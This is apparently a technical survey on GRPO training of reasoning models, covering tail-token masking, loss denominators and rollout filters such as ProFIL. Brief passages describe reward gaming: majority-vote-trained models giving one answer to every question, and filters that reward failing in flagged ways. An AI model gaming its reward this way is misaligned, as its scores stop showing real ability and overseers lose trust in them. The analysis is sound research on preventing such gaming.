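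Two papers give indirect evidence that this incentive matters. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested masks that removed whole truncated responses from the update. With one of them, accuracy on the responses that finished kept rising while overall training accuracy fell, as we would expect if the model no longer had an incentive to finish. The final recipe used no such mask, because negative advantages on truncated responses made the model use tokens more efficiently and did not limit later gains. *Ring-Zero* (2026) compared two output formats when training a trillion-parameter model. With the format that did not require an end-of-text token, responses rapidly grew longer while the reward stayed flat.

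*SimpleOPD* (He, Lei et al., 2026) masked the stop tokens, end-of-thinking and end-of-text, during distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on each token. The teacher wrote much longer responses than the student had room for, and its feedback kept discouraging the student from stopping. Masking that feedback on the stop tokens helped at first, but the share of truncated responses still rose sharply late in training. Evidently, a stop token's probability can change even when the token is excluded from the loss. Adding a KL penalty that kept the student close to its starting policy brought truncation to nearly zero.

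The obvious remedy is to mask the tail but keep the stop token. As a side effect, at token 400 in the example, this keeps the token where rollout 4 stops but masks the tokens where rollouts 1 to 3 continue.

| What the mask covers | Push from continuing (rollouts 1–3) | Push from stopping (rollout 4) | Net push towards stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Whole tail, with stop tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
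| Tail without stop tokens | 0 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

The third mask works as a bonus for ending the reasoning once the answer is correct, because it selects a token by its content, keeping the choice to stop and dropping the choice to continue. The trainer may want this, but it changes the GRPO objective as well as reducing noise. Text after the end-of-thinking token can stay in the loss without this effect, because there the mask selects by position and keeps every choice the model makes.

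When answers are verified, the sensible default is to keep the end-of-thinking token, the final answer with its formatting, and the end-of-text token unmasked, because the reward depends on all of them. A model that correctly works out 204 but then boxes 344 gets a 0, even if an answer forced earlier would have been right. *GRIT* protects a similar set of tokens, including the tags around the reasoning and the answer, mathematical operators, and punctuation.

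*Don't Peek at the Answer* masks the contents of the answer box but not the formatting around it, because it trains without correct answers and rewards each rollout according to how many others in its group reach the same answer. A model can raise that reward by giving the same answer to every question, and in the paper's comparison runs, models trained with majority voting ended up doing this. This shortcut doesn't work when a verifier checks answers against the correct one.

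### Masked tokens still change

A tail mask leaves every advantage unchanged, and the masked tokens receive neither credit nor a penalty. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) removes credit in some rollouts and adds a penalty in others. For words that tend to set off overthinking, it multiplies the advantage by zero in some correct rollouts, which removes their credit but doesn't make them less likely. In wrong rollouts, where the advantage is negative, it multiplies the advantage by a factor above one, which does make those words less likely.

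The probabilities of masked tokens still change, partly because of the KL penalty. In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) mask tokens by setting their advantage to zero, but they also train with a small KL coefficient of 0.0001. Because the KL term is separate from the advantage, it still pulls the masked tokens towards the reference model. This could be a useful safeguard if the reference model stops promptly, but if the reference model rambles, the penalty helps to preserve that behaviour.

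The larger cause is that all tokens share the same weights. Deng and colleagues estimate how much an update on one token changes the probability of another. In a simplified model that treats the network's internal representations as free variables, the effect of token $b$ on token $a$ is proportional to

$$\langle e_a-\pi_a,\; e_b-\pi_b\rangle\,\langle h_a,\; h_b\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the text before the token, $\pi$ is its list of predicted probabilities, and $e$ is a list with 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for every other token. The product is large when the contexts are similar and the prediction errors are similar. Deng and colleagues also found that a small share of tokens had most of the influence on correct responses. Training on only those tokens worked about as well as ordinary GRPO.

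This suggests another explanation for the run that Wei and colleagues examined. A phrase such as "let me check" can be useful before the answer and receive credit there. The context in the tail is similar, so the phrase becomes more likely there too, which would explain why checking words became more common both before and after the answer. A tail mask would not prevent this.

Other results also suggest that training can change reasoning that receives no direct gradient. In *Ring-Zero*, responses kept getting longer on easy questions that the model got right on its first attempt. *Ring-Zero* attributes this to the token-level loss, which it describes as giving longer responses more credit. But if every rollout for such a question is correct, that question produces no gradient, and the extra length must come from updates on other questions. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026)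 trains a model only to state its confidence in its current answer, for instance "72%", and masks the loss on all reasoning tokens. According to its title, this still improves reasoning efficiency.

Training on tails can also affect the reasoning before the answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate rollouts cut off at the first or the sixth candidate answer, using the same number of training tokens. Models trained on the longer rollouts scored 4.05 points higher in accuracy, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. This is a reason to doubt that text after the answer is useless for training. It is not evidence that masking would lower accuracy by 4 points, because imitating another model's text is different from GRPO and the zero-average argument doesn't apply to it.

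### Random masks and fixed cuts

A different group of methods masks tokens at random to save computation. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, leave the rewards and advantages alone, include token $t$ with probability $p_t$, and divide its loss by $p_t$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{m_t}{p_t}\,\ell_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{m_t}{p_t}\right]=1$$

If the trainer includes a token half the time and doubles its weight when it appears, the average gradient is the same as with every token included. This is called Horvitz–Thompson or inverse-probability weighting, and it works for any inclusion probability above zero. It can't correct for a mask that always drops a token, because that token's term never enters the gradient.

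Sang and colleagues compared four versions of GRPO over five runs each. One used every token, and another used a random half of them. A third kept the start of each rollout up to a random point, with a minimum of 100 tokens, and the last always kept the first half, without any correction. These are the average accuracies for Qwen3-8B:

| Tokens in the loss | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
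| All | 76.8% | 25.7% | 20.2% |
| Random half | 76.8% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| Start, up to a random point | 76.4% | 23.6% | 20.1% |
| Always the first half | 63.3% | 19.0% | 15.9% |

Random masking nearly matches full training here, and the fixed cut is clearly worse. The results are less clear for the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 17.0% on AIME 2024 with random cutoffs and 25.9% with ordinary GRPO. Sang and colleagues count this as a match because the confidence intervals overlap, but with only five runs, that overlap is weak evidence of a match.

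The failure of the fixed cut is a reason for caution about tail masking, but it doesn't test tail masking directly. In the example group, keeping only the first half of each rollout would remove only tail tokens from rollouts 1 to 3, but it would also remove half of the solution in rollout 4 and 1,000 tokens from each wrong rollout. Every final answer and stop token would be lost. A tail mask with a good boundary avoids most of this. But like the fixed cut, it gives some tokens zero probability of being kept, so inverse-probability weighting can't justify it. The justification has to come from the zero-average argument, and it depends on that argument's assumptions.

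Random masking also adds noise. Keeping half the tokens at double weight doubles the average squared size of each token's contribution. Random cutoffs put the largest weights at the end of the rollout. If the cutoff is drawn uniformly from rollout 1's 2,000 tokens, token 400 is kept 80% of the time and has a weight of 1.25 when kept, while token 1,900 is kept about 5% of the time and has a weight of about 20. On Qwen3-8B, random cutoffs reduced peak memory by 18% and update time by 29%, though the model still had to generate every rollout in full.

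*Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also saves generation time, by picking a random stopping position before the student model starts writing and never generating the rest. It rounds the position up to the end of a block to avoid extreme weights. With a limit of 16,384 tokens and blocks of 1,024, the largest possible weight falls from 16,384 to 16. The paper's runs generated 25–48% fewer tokens with similar accuracy. Stopping early works in distillation because the loss on a token depends only on the text up to that token and the teacher's feedback there. GRPO can't use this method directly, since a verifier needs the final answer before any token can have an advantage.

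GRPO could still apply random masking only to the tail. The trainer would keep every token up to the commitment point, then keep the tail in a random tenth of the rollouts and multiply its loss by ten. With a constant denominator, the expected update would match that of unmasked GRPO, including the signals about stopping and answer drift, and a misplaced boundary would cause no bias. However, the update would be noisier because the tail's average squared contribution would be ten times as large as with no mask. This would save computation but lose the noise reduction that masking the tail was supposed to provide.

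## Choosing the loss denominator once tokens are masked

With a constant denominator, the tail's contributions to the gradient cancel on average, so masking them changes only the noise. Original GRPO divides by each rollout's own length, including the tail, so the number of tokens the model writes after the answer affects the weight of every token in the rollout. Masking the tail also requires deciding whether masked tokens still count towards that length.

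### How own-length division trains the tail

For a rollout with a prefix $u$ of $|u|$ tokens and a tail $v$ of $|v|$ tokens, own-length division multiplies every token's score vector by $A/(|u|+|v|)$. If the prefix already settles the reward, the advantage $A$ doesn't depend on the tail, but the denominator does. The tail's average contribution is therefore no longer zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A\,s_v}{|u|+|v|}\,\Big|\,u\right] = A\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|u|+|v|}\,\Big|\,u\right]$$

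When $A$ is positive, this pushes the model towards a higher average 1/length, which means shorter tails. When $A$ is negative, it pushes towards longer text. Schwab (2026) uses the same identity for whole responses in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*.

At token 400, the model stops with probability 1/4. Rollout 4 stops there and pushes the stop token's logit up by 0.75/400 = 0.001875. Rollouts 1 to 3 continue and together push it down by 3 × 0.25/2,000 = 0.000375. The two pushes cancelled with a constant denominator, but here the push towards stopping is five times as strong, for a net 0.0015. If all four rollouts had been wrong, with an advantage of −1, the net push would have been the same size but towards continuing.

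*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO's constant denominator to correct it. In its experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited that growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by $\sigma$, the comparison doesn't isolate the denominator's effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) suggests that wrong responses cause much of the growth. A simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and wrong responses than when trained on correct ones alone.

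A tail mask based on the correct answer removes the pressure towards brevity from correct rollouts but mostly leaves wrong rollouts alone, so they keep pushing towards longer wrong answers. Masking tails to curb rambling while still dividing each rollout's loss by its own length could therefore make responses longer, though this is a prediction from the algebra, not a measured result. Leaving the stop token unmasked would counteract this, since rollout 4 would then contribute its full 0.001875 with nothing from rollouts 1 to 3 to offset it.

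### The example group under four denominators

After masking the tails of rollouts 1 to 3, the trainer can divide the loss by the number of tokens kept in each rollout, each rollout's original length, a constant, or the number of tokens kept in the whole group. The table shows the weight each choice puts on a token, leaving out the factor of 1/8 that averages over the group. The positive share is the fraction of the total absolute weight that falls on correct rollouts.

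| Denominator | Token in rollouts 1–3 | Token in rollout 4 | Token in a wrong rollout | Total per rollout: 1–3 / 4 / wrong | Positive share, before → after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout's kept tokens | 1/400 | 1/400 | 1/2,000 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 50% → 50% |
| Rollout's original length | 1/2,000 | 1/400 | 1/2,000 | 0.2 / 1 / 1 | 50% → 29% |
| Constant (2,000) | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 1 | 44% → 17% |
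| Group's kept tokens (9,600) | 1/1,200 | 1/1,200 | 1/1,200 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 1.67 | 44% → 17% |

Dividing by the number of kept tokens restores each rollout's total weight to 1. The mask removes four fifths of the tokens in rollouts 1 to 3, so the weight of each prefix token rises fivefold, from 1/2,000 to 1/400. This increase can happen unintentionally. The typical masked-mean function that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reproduces divides by the sum of the mask, so setting tail entries to zero shrinks the denominator.

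Song and colleagues deliberately divide the loss by the number of kept tokens, as do Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *MTSQL-R1*, which trains a model to write database queries over several turns. Excluding tool output from that count seems natural because the model didn't write it. That reason doesn't apply to a masked tail, which the model did write.

Dividing by the original length leaves rollouts 1 to 3 with a weight of 0.2 each and rollout 4 with a weight of 1, although all four had equal weight before masking. *TTPO* (2026), which applies the GRPO loss only to wrong rollouts, also divides by the original length. It keeps the half of the tokens that look most anomalous, so each rollout loses about half its weight. Sang and colleagues use the same denominator, but their inverse-probability weights restore the total on average.

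A constant denominator leaves the weight of each remaining token unchanged. The positive share falls only because masking removes 4,800 tokens with an advantage of +1 from the loss.

Dividing by the group count gives tokens the same relative weights as dividing by the constant, but masking then raises the weight of every remaining token, including those in wrong rollouts, from 1/1,800 to 1/1,200. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, defines this average over the unmasked tokens of the whole batch, so masking tokens in one group changes the influence of the others. For example, if the batch holds the example group and a second group that also has 14,400 tokens but no tails, each group has half the tokens before masking. Afterwards the example group has 9,600 of the remaining 24,000, or 40%, so prompts with long tails lose influence to prompts without them.

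### When the lost weight matters

With a constant denominator, the fall from 44% to 17% doesn't bias the expected update, because the tail terms averaged zero under the conditions given earlier. Dividing by the group count gives nearly the same result, as long as the batch is large enough that the count varies little.

Reweighting all the correct rollouts together also preserves the update's expected direction. Schwab proves this for right-or-wrong rewards when the weights are constant among correct responses and constant among wrong ones, so that only the expected update's size changes. Making correct responses more likely as a class is the same as making wrong ones less likely, so both halves of the update point the same way on average. We can apply this to masked rollouts by treating each one as if it ended at its commitment point. In the example, dividing by kept tokens gives 1/400 to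 every token of a correct solution and 1/2,000 to every token of a wrong rollout. This five-to-one ratio affects the step's size and noise, but not its expected direction.

The direction can change when weights differ among correct responses. Schwab constructs a case with three possible outcomes: a failure after 100 steps (10% probability), a success after one step (10%), and a success after 100 steps (80%). Dividing by each response's own length favours the one-step success so strongly that the long success loses probability and the failure becomes more likely. With these probabilities, the reversal happens only if the long success is more than 32.7 times as long as the short one. In the example group, the ratio is 5 before masking.

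In another of Schwab's simulations, length-normalised training lost reward at first but later overtook training without normalisation, so a bad step doesn't necessarily make the whole run worse.

In practice, commitment points vary between rollouts. If one correct rollout reaches the answer at token 200 and another at token 1,000, dividing by kept tokens gives each token of the shorter solution five times the weight, which replaces the preference for short tails with a preference for short solutions. Dividing by the original length still makes a solution's weight depend on the tail that follows it. If tail length is unrelated to how the model solved the problem, this only adds noise. But if one style of solution tends to lead into long checking, training will favour the other styles.

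The analysis above applies to the average update from fresh samples. When a recipe reuses a batch, as *DAPO* does, clipping starts to drop terms. In DAPO, tokens with a positive advantage stop contributing once their probability has risen by 28%, and tokens with a negative advantage stop once theirs has fallen by 20%. The remaining terms may not balance, and after a tail mask most of the weight is negative.

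*TTPO* points to a related problem with small samples. In ordinary GRPO, positive gradients offset mistaken penalties on good tokens in failed rollouts. A tail mask removes some of those positive gradients, especially for phrases such as "let me check", which occur both in tails and in wrong rollouts. This matters less with a constant denominator because the mask still lowers the total noise, although a larger share of the remaining noise comes from penalties.

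A wrong boundary is the more serious worry, and the harm it does depends heavily on the denominator. In the earlier case, the boundary in rollout 1 lands at token 100 instead of token 400. With a constant denominator, each of the first 100 tokens keeps its weight of 1/2,000. If the trainer divides by the number of kept tokens, each gets 1/100, twenty times its unmasked weight, although these tokens may do little more than restate the problem.

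In the extreme case, the mask covers all of the reasoning, as it could in Dalton's addition problems. The denominator is then zero unless the recipe exempts the final answer from the mask, and if that answer is 20 tokens long, those 20 tokens carry the full weight of a 2,000-token rollout.

### Sign-length coupling and Balanced Aggregation

Huang and colleagues analyse how response length affects the balance between correct and wrong rollouts. With $N$ for the number of tokens in the group, they rewrite the token-count objective as

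$$\mathcal J_{\text{count}} \propto \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

where $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong rollouts, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average token terms in each class, without the advantage. The class with longer rollouts gets more weight. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling. In the example, $\bar T_+$ is 1,600 and $\bar T_-$ is 2,000. Counting only kept tokens, $\bar T_+$ drops to 400, so a tail mask makes the coupling much stronger.

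They regard the coupling as a bias, which is fair only if the goal is to give both classes equal weight. If the goal is to raise expected reward, a constant denominator produces this coupling as part of the ordinary policy gradient. Multiplying an average token term by the average length gives the average sum over a rollout, so on the first update the bracket equals the difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ in the group-standard-deviation identity.

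It does show up in training curves, though. Wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were systematically longer than correct ones, and the policy-gradient loss stayed far above zero when divided by the token count, but near zero when each response's loss was divided by that response's length. The example group would show the same thing on the first update, with a loss of 0.11 before masking and 0.67 after. A high value here mostly reflects how many tokens have positive or negative advantages, so it isn't evidence that the model is getting worse.

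Balanced Aggregation, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, averages over tokens within each class and then weights the two averages by the number of rollouts:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the token counts of the two classes. Like own-length division, this removes the coupling, but it doesn't force a short correct rollout and a long one to count equally.

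Huang and colleagues compared it with dividing by each response's own length and with dividing by the token count, keeping the rest of the DAPO recipe unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with responses of up to 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with responses of up to 8,192, on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 128 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, first at its peak during training and then at the last step.

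| Model and training set | Own length | Token count | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

Balanced Aggregation had the highest peak accuracy in two of the four settings and the highest final accuracy in three. Two of those three final leads are only about 0.3 points. The third, 2.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k, is more convincing. In all four settings, accuracy fell more between the peak and the last step with the token count as denominator than with Balanced Aggregation.

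Huang and colleagues also try to explain why dividing by the token count suited Qwen2.5-Math-7B better, while dividing by each rollout's own length suited Qwen3-1.7B. Response lengths varied more in the Qwen2.5 runs, which makes equal weighting of rollouts more harmful. In the Qwen3 runs, the gap between correct and wrong lengths was larger, which strengthens the coupling. The explanation is plausible, but the pattern has exceptions. On DAPO-17k, own-length division gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the better final accuracy, and on Polaris, dividing by the token count gave Qwen3-1.7B the better peak.

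None of these runs used a tail mask. In theory, Balanced Aggregation suits one well, provided that $N_+$ counts only kept tokens. In the example, it gives 1/400 to each prefix token in a correct rollout and 1/2,000 to each token in a wrong one, the same weights as dividing by each rollout's kept tokens. The two rules differ when solutions vary in length. For solutions of 200 and 600 tokens, dividing by each rollout's kept tokens gives weights of 1/200 and 1/600, while Balanced Aggregation gives every token 1/400, which comes close to Schwab's condition of constant weights within each class.

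It also reduces the effect of boundary errors. With the boundary in rollout 1 at token 100, the weight of each correct token rises only from 1/400 to 1/325. But if $N_+$ still counted the masked tokens, the positive share would fall to 20%, and the method would no longer balance the classes.

### What speaks for each rule

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes giving each rollout equal weight as intuitive because we care about outcomes rather than individual tokens. Dividing each rollout's loss by its number of kept tokens keeps those weights equal after masking. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared own-length division with a token average on two versions of Qwen3-8B. The token average worked better on the base model, while own-length division learned faster on the aligned version and reached higher accuracy on most datasets. Those runs also had no tail masks,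 so they did not test the effect of boundary errors, which are the main concern with dividing by kept tokens.

Dividing a rollout's loss by its number of kept tokens can also reduce gradient noise. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe that the noise in a rollout's summed gradient grows roughly in proportion to its length, and they confirm this with 128 responses to a mathematics question. Weighting long rollouts less therefore reduces noise. By their formula, extended to masked rollouts, the example group after masking would have about 25% less noise relative to signal if the loss were divided by kept tokens rather than by a constant. Dividing by the original length would reduce it by only about 6%.

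The method from He and colleagues weights each rollout by 1/length and rescales the weights to a constant sum. They call the result unbiased, but their proof treats lengths as fixed and assumes that long and short rollouts estimate the same gradient. The policy determines the lengths, and this dependence creates the pressure on the tail, so rescaling the weights doesn't remove that pressure. The practical gain can still be large. On CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, adding the method to DAPO let a 3-billion-parameter model reach DAPO's step-1,000 accuracy by step 375.

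*DAPO* switched the denominator to the total token count for two reasons. When each response's loss is divided by its own length, each token in a good long solution counts for little, so the model learns less from it. Long responses full of gibberish or repetition also get too small a penalty per token. The switch raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, but *DAPO* also reports steadier training and healthier growth in length. Once the tail is masked, the argument about repetition still holds for wrong rollouts but not for correct ones, where the repetition is mostly in the tail.

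*Learning When to Think* (2026) divided the loss by the total token count when training a model that switches between brief and long reasoning. Dividing each response's loss by its own length would have given weaker gradients to the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

The original length is the weakest choice of denominator for tail masks because it reduces the weight of the solutions with the longest tails without correcting for the masked tokens. It is better suited to random masks such as those of Sang and colleagues.

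A constant denominator is the safest default for masking tails, because the mask then removes the tokens it covers without changing the weight of any other token in the batch. In particular, masking from an early point in a rollout doesn't give the tokens before it more weight. The drawback is noise, which Shen and colleagues also identify as a drawback of Dr. GRPO.

*Falcon Perception-HD* divides the loss by a constant and masks some tokens. Its model lists the objects in an image, and a good response can run to more than 30,000 tokens while a less complete one is a tenth as long. If each response's loss were divided by its own length, each token of the less complete list would get about ten times the gradient for the same advantage, which would discourage the model from finding more objects.

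The constant affects only the overall scale of the gradient. Using DAPO's maximum length of 20,480 tokens instead of 2,000 would make the example group's gradient about ten times smaller. An adaptive optimiser such as AdamW compensates for most of that difference, but a fixed limit on the gradient norm does not, so a run that changes the constant may need a new limit.

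## Filtering whole rollouts before or after the advantages are computed

Unlike a token mask, a rollout filter can change the advantages in a group. Two recipes that both drop rambling rollouts can give the remaining ones quite different values, depending on whether they filter before or after computing the advantages. This order may also determine whether the filter discourages long tails or encourages them.

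Suppose a filter flags rollouts 1 to 3 in the example group for their 1,600-token tails. That leaves rollout 4, which is correct, and the four wrong rollouts.

### Four ways to treat a flagged rollout

Filtering before the advantages are computed leaves five rewards (1, 0, 0, 0 and 0), with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Rollout 4 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2, and each remaining wrong rollout gets −0.5.

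A late filter acts only after normalisation, so rollout 4 keeps its +1 and the wrong rollouts keep their −1.

The trainer can also set the flagged rollouts' rewards to 0 and include them in the group's mean and standard deviation. Only one of the eight rewards is then 1, so rollout 4 gets +2.65 and the wrong rollouts get −0.38. We can call this treatment zero-and-drop if the trainer then sets the flagged rollouts' advantages to zero, and zero-and-keep if it trains on them at −0.38, like any other failure.

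| Treatment | Rollout 4 | Each wrong rollout | Each flagged rollout | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Early filter | +2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Late filter | +1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Zero-and-drop | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 | +1.13 |
| Zero-and-keep | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |

Under the late filter and zero-and-drop, the advantages no longer sum to zero. If a late filter dropped rollouts at random, these sums would average out over many groups and only add noise. But here the filter drops one kind of rollout, so the sum tends to have the same sign at every step.

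Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. To save training time, they sampled 64 rollouts per prompt and trained on the subset of 16 with the highest reward variance. With right-or-wrong rewards, that means eight correct and eight wrong rollouts where possible. On grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, computing the reward statistics from the 16 kept rollouts worked better than using all 64. They suggest that it helps when the advantages in the update sum to zero.

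Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If 48 of the 64 rollouts are correct, normalizing over the full group gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The advantages in a subset of eight correct and eight wrong rollouts then sum to −9.2, so the update mostly pushes probabilities down. But this filter selects rollouts by their reward, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a trait such as a long tail.

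Filtering also means choosing which tokens to count in the loss denominator. Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), the early filter from *Sample More to Think Less*, divides by the token count of the whole sampled group, including the rejected responses, which is 14,400 tokens in the example. Counting only the five kept rollouts would reduce the denominator to 8,400 and give each remaining token 71% more weight.

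### Which treatments discourage long tails

Let $q$ be the probability that a rollout passes the filter, $a$ the accuracy of the rollouts that pass, and $b$ the accuracy of the flagged ones. Overall accuracy is then $p = qa + (1-q)b$. In a large group the mean that the trainer subtracts is nearly constant, so call it $m$. When flagged rollouts get zero advantage, the expected update before division by $\sigma$ is

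$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1_{\text{kept}}\,(R-m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta(qa) - m\,\nabla_\theta q = q\,\nabla_\theta a + (a-m)\,\nabla_\theta q$$

The first step works because $qa$ is the probability that a rollout is both kept and correct, and $q$ is the probability that it is kept. The term $q\,\nabla a$ makes the kept rollouts more accurate, and it is the same whichever mean the trainer subtracts. The other term changes how often rollouts pass the filter. If we hold $a$ fixed, only this other term remains, and the sign of $a-m$ determines whether training discourages the flagged behaviour.

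The early filter subtracts the mean of the kept rollouts, so $m = a$ and the push is zero. The late filter subtracts the overall mean, so $m = p$. Zero-and-drop counts flagged rollouts as zeros in the mean, so $m = qa$. Zero-and-keep also subtracts $qa$, but from every rollout, including the flagged ones, so the subtraction has no effect on average. The update is $\nabla(qa)$, and the push on $q$ is $a$.

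| Treatment | Push towards passing the filter | In the example group |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $a-b$ | −0.8 |
| Early filter | $0$ | 0 |
| Late filter | $a-p$ | −0.3 |
| Zero-and-drop | $a(1-q)$ | +0.075 |
| Zero-and-keep | $a$ | +0.2 |

The last column uses the observed shares: five of eight rollouts pass the filter, one of those five is correct, and all three flagged rollouts are correct. Dividing by $\sigma$ changes the size of the push but not its sign. The derivation assumes that the loss denominator is constant and clipping is inactive. Dividing the loss by length would add the pressures on length described earlier.

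The late filter is the one to worry about, because it rewards the behaviour it was supposed to remove if flagged rollouts are more accurate than the others. In the example, rollouts that pass the filter have an average advantage of −0.6, while flagged rollouts get 0, so training favours flagged rollouts. Since $a-p = (1-q)(a-b)$, the late filter's push on the flagged behaviour is ordinary GRPO's push multiplied by the share of flagged rollouts. The filter can weaken that push, but it can't reverse it.

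Whether this happens depends on what the filter looks for. Long responses are often less accurate. *Sample More to Think Less* found that longer responses were more likely to be wrong on 72% of the AIME 2025 questions that a Phi-4 reasoning model answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong responses tended to be longer in Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO. In such cases, a late filter on total length would discourage length. But under the first-correct rule, a rollout that never reaches the correct answer has no tail, so a filter on tails will tend to flag the more accurate rollouts. A late filter is therefore a poor choice for tails.

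Zero-and-drop always discourages the flagged behaviour, but its push weakens as training makes that behaviour rarer. It is $0.5a$ when half the rollouts are flagged and $0.05a$ when 5% are. The push from zero-and-keep does not weaken in this way.

According to the derivation, an early filter should stop GRPO from encouraging a trait, but it should not train the model away from that trait. The GFPO results look much like this. In those experiments, Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on only the shortest responses in each group. Its responses averaged 9,500 tokens over five benchmarks before this training, and ordinary GRPO raised the average to 13,000. Keeping the shortest 6 of 8 gave 12,900, the shortest 8 of 16 gave 12,000, and the shortest 4 of 24 gave 11,000. Stricter filtering prevented more of the growth, but responses were still longer on average than before training.

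The match is not a clean test because GFPO keeps a fixed number of responses, so whether one is kept depends on the others in its group, and because its reward already included a length penalty. *Sample More to Think Less* also notes that keeping the shortest responses gives no gradient beyond the end of the longest one kept, so a KL penalty has to constrain the policy there. A variant that ranked responses by reward per token kept some long wrong ones, which then received negative advantages. This variant reduced the average response length to 10,200 tokens, with accuracy close to GRPO's.

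Holding $a$ fixed also hides an incentive to fail in ways that the filter flags. Under the first three treatments, a wrong rollout that passes the filter gets a negative advantage, while a flagged one gets 0, so training favors flagged failures over unflagged ones. As flagged failures replace unflagged ones, the accuracy of the kept rollouts rises even if the model solves no more problems. Zero-and-keep removes this incentive because it gives both kinds of failure the same advantage.

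The filter also penalises correct reasoning. In rollouts 1 to 3, the 400 tokens that solve the problem now get an advantage of −0.38, the same as the tokens of a wrong answer, although nearly identical reasoning in rollout 4 gets +2.65. The advantages of the four solutions still sum to +1.51, so training favours them on balance, but without the filter they would sum to +4.

### ProFIL

ProFIL, a method Parekh and Goyal published in May 2026, uses zero-and-drop to reduce tails. Its probe, a small classifier trained on forced answers, uses the model's internal activations instead of its text to estimate the probability that each reasoning step comes after the commitment point. On held-out data, the probe ranked a step from a tail above a step from before the commitment point 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the domain.

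During GRPO, a frozen copy of the starting model processes each of the policy's rollouts, and the frozen probe scores the rollout from that copy's activations at two layers. Changing the policy's own activations therefore can't lower the score unless the text also changes. Scoring takes about 319 milliseconds per programming rollout, compared with about 533 for a training pass on a comparable rollout.

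The mean probability over all steps, $\bar p_i$, is the score of rollout $i$. The filter flags the rollout if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Parekh and Goyal used 0.2 for programming, where correct answers were rare, and 0.5 for the other domains. In the notation used here, with $R_i$ for the verifier's reward,

$$\tilde r_i = \mathbf 1[\bar p_i<\tau]\,R_i, \qquad \hat A_i = \mathbf 1[\bar p_i<\tau]\;\frac{\tilde r_i-\mu(\tilde r)}{\sigma(\tilde r)+\epsilon}$$

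The mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. According to an appendix, flagged rollouts count as zeros in these statistics, and leaving them out would change the other rollouts' advantages. Rollout 4's advantage is +2.65 with the flagged rollouts included and +2 without them.

Parekh and Goyal compared ProFIL with ordinary GRPO on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using eight rollouts per prompt. They tested grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), software agents that call tools (ToolUse), and multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Redux). The tail rate below is the share of test responses that the probe scored at 0.9 or higher. For ToolUse, it is the share of planning blocks in a response that scored 0.9 or higher, averaged over responses.

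| Domain (test items) | Tail rate, GRPO → ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO → ProFIL | Reasoning length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (500) | 0.6% → 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | 2,351 → 1,895 |
| LiveCodeBench (131) | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% greedy; 30% → 37% sampled peak | 12,382 → 11,875 |
| ToolUse (68) | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% | 1,248 → 1,018 |
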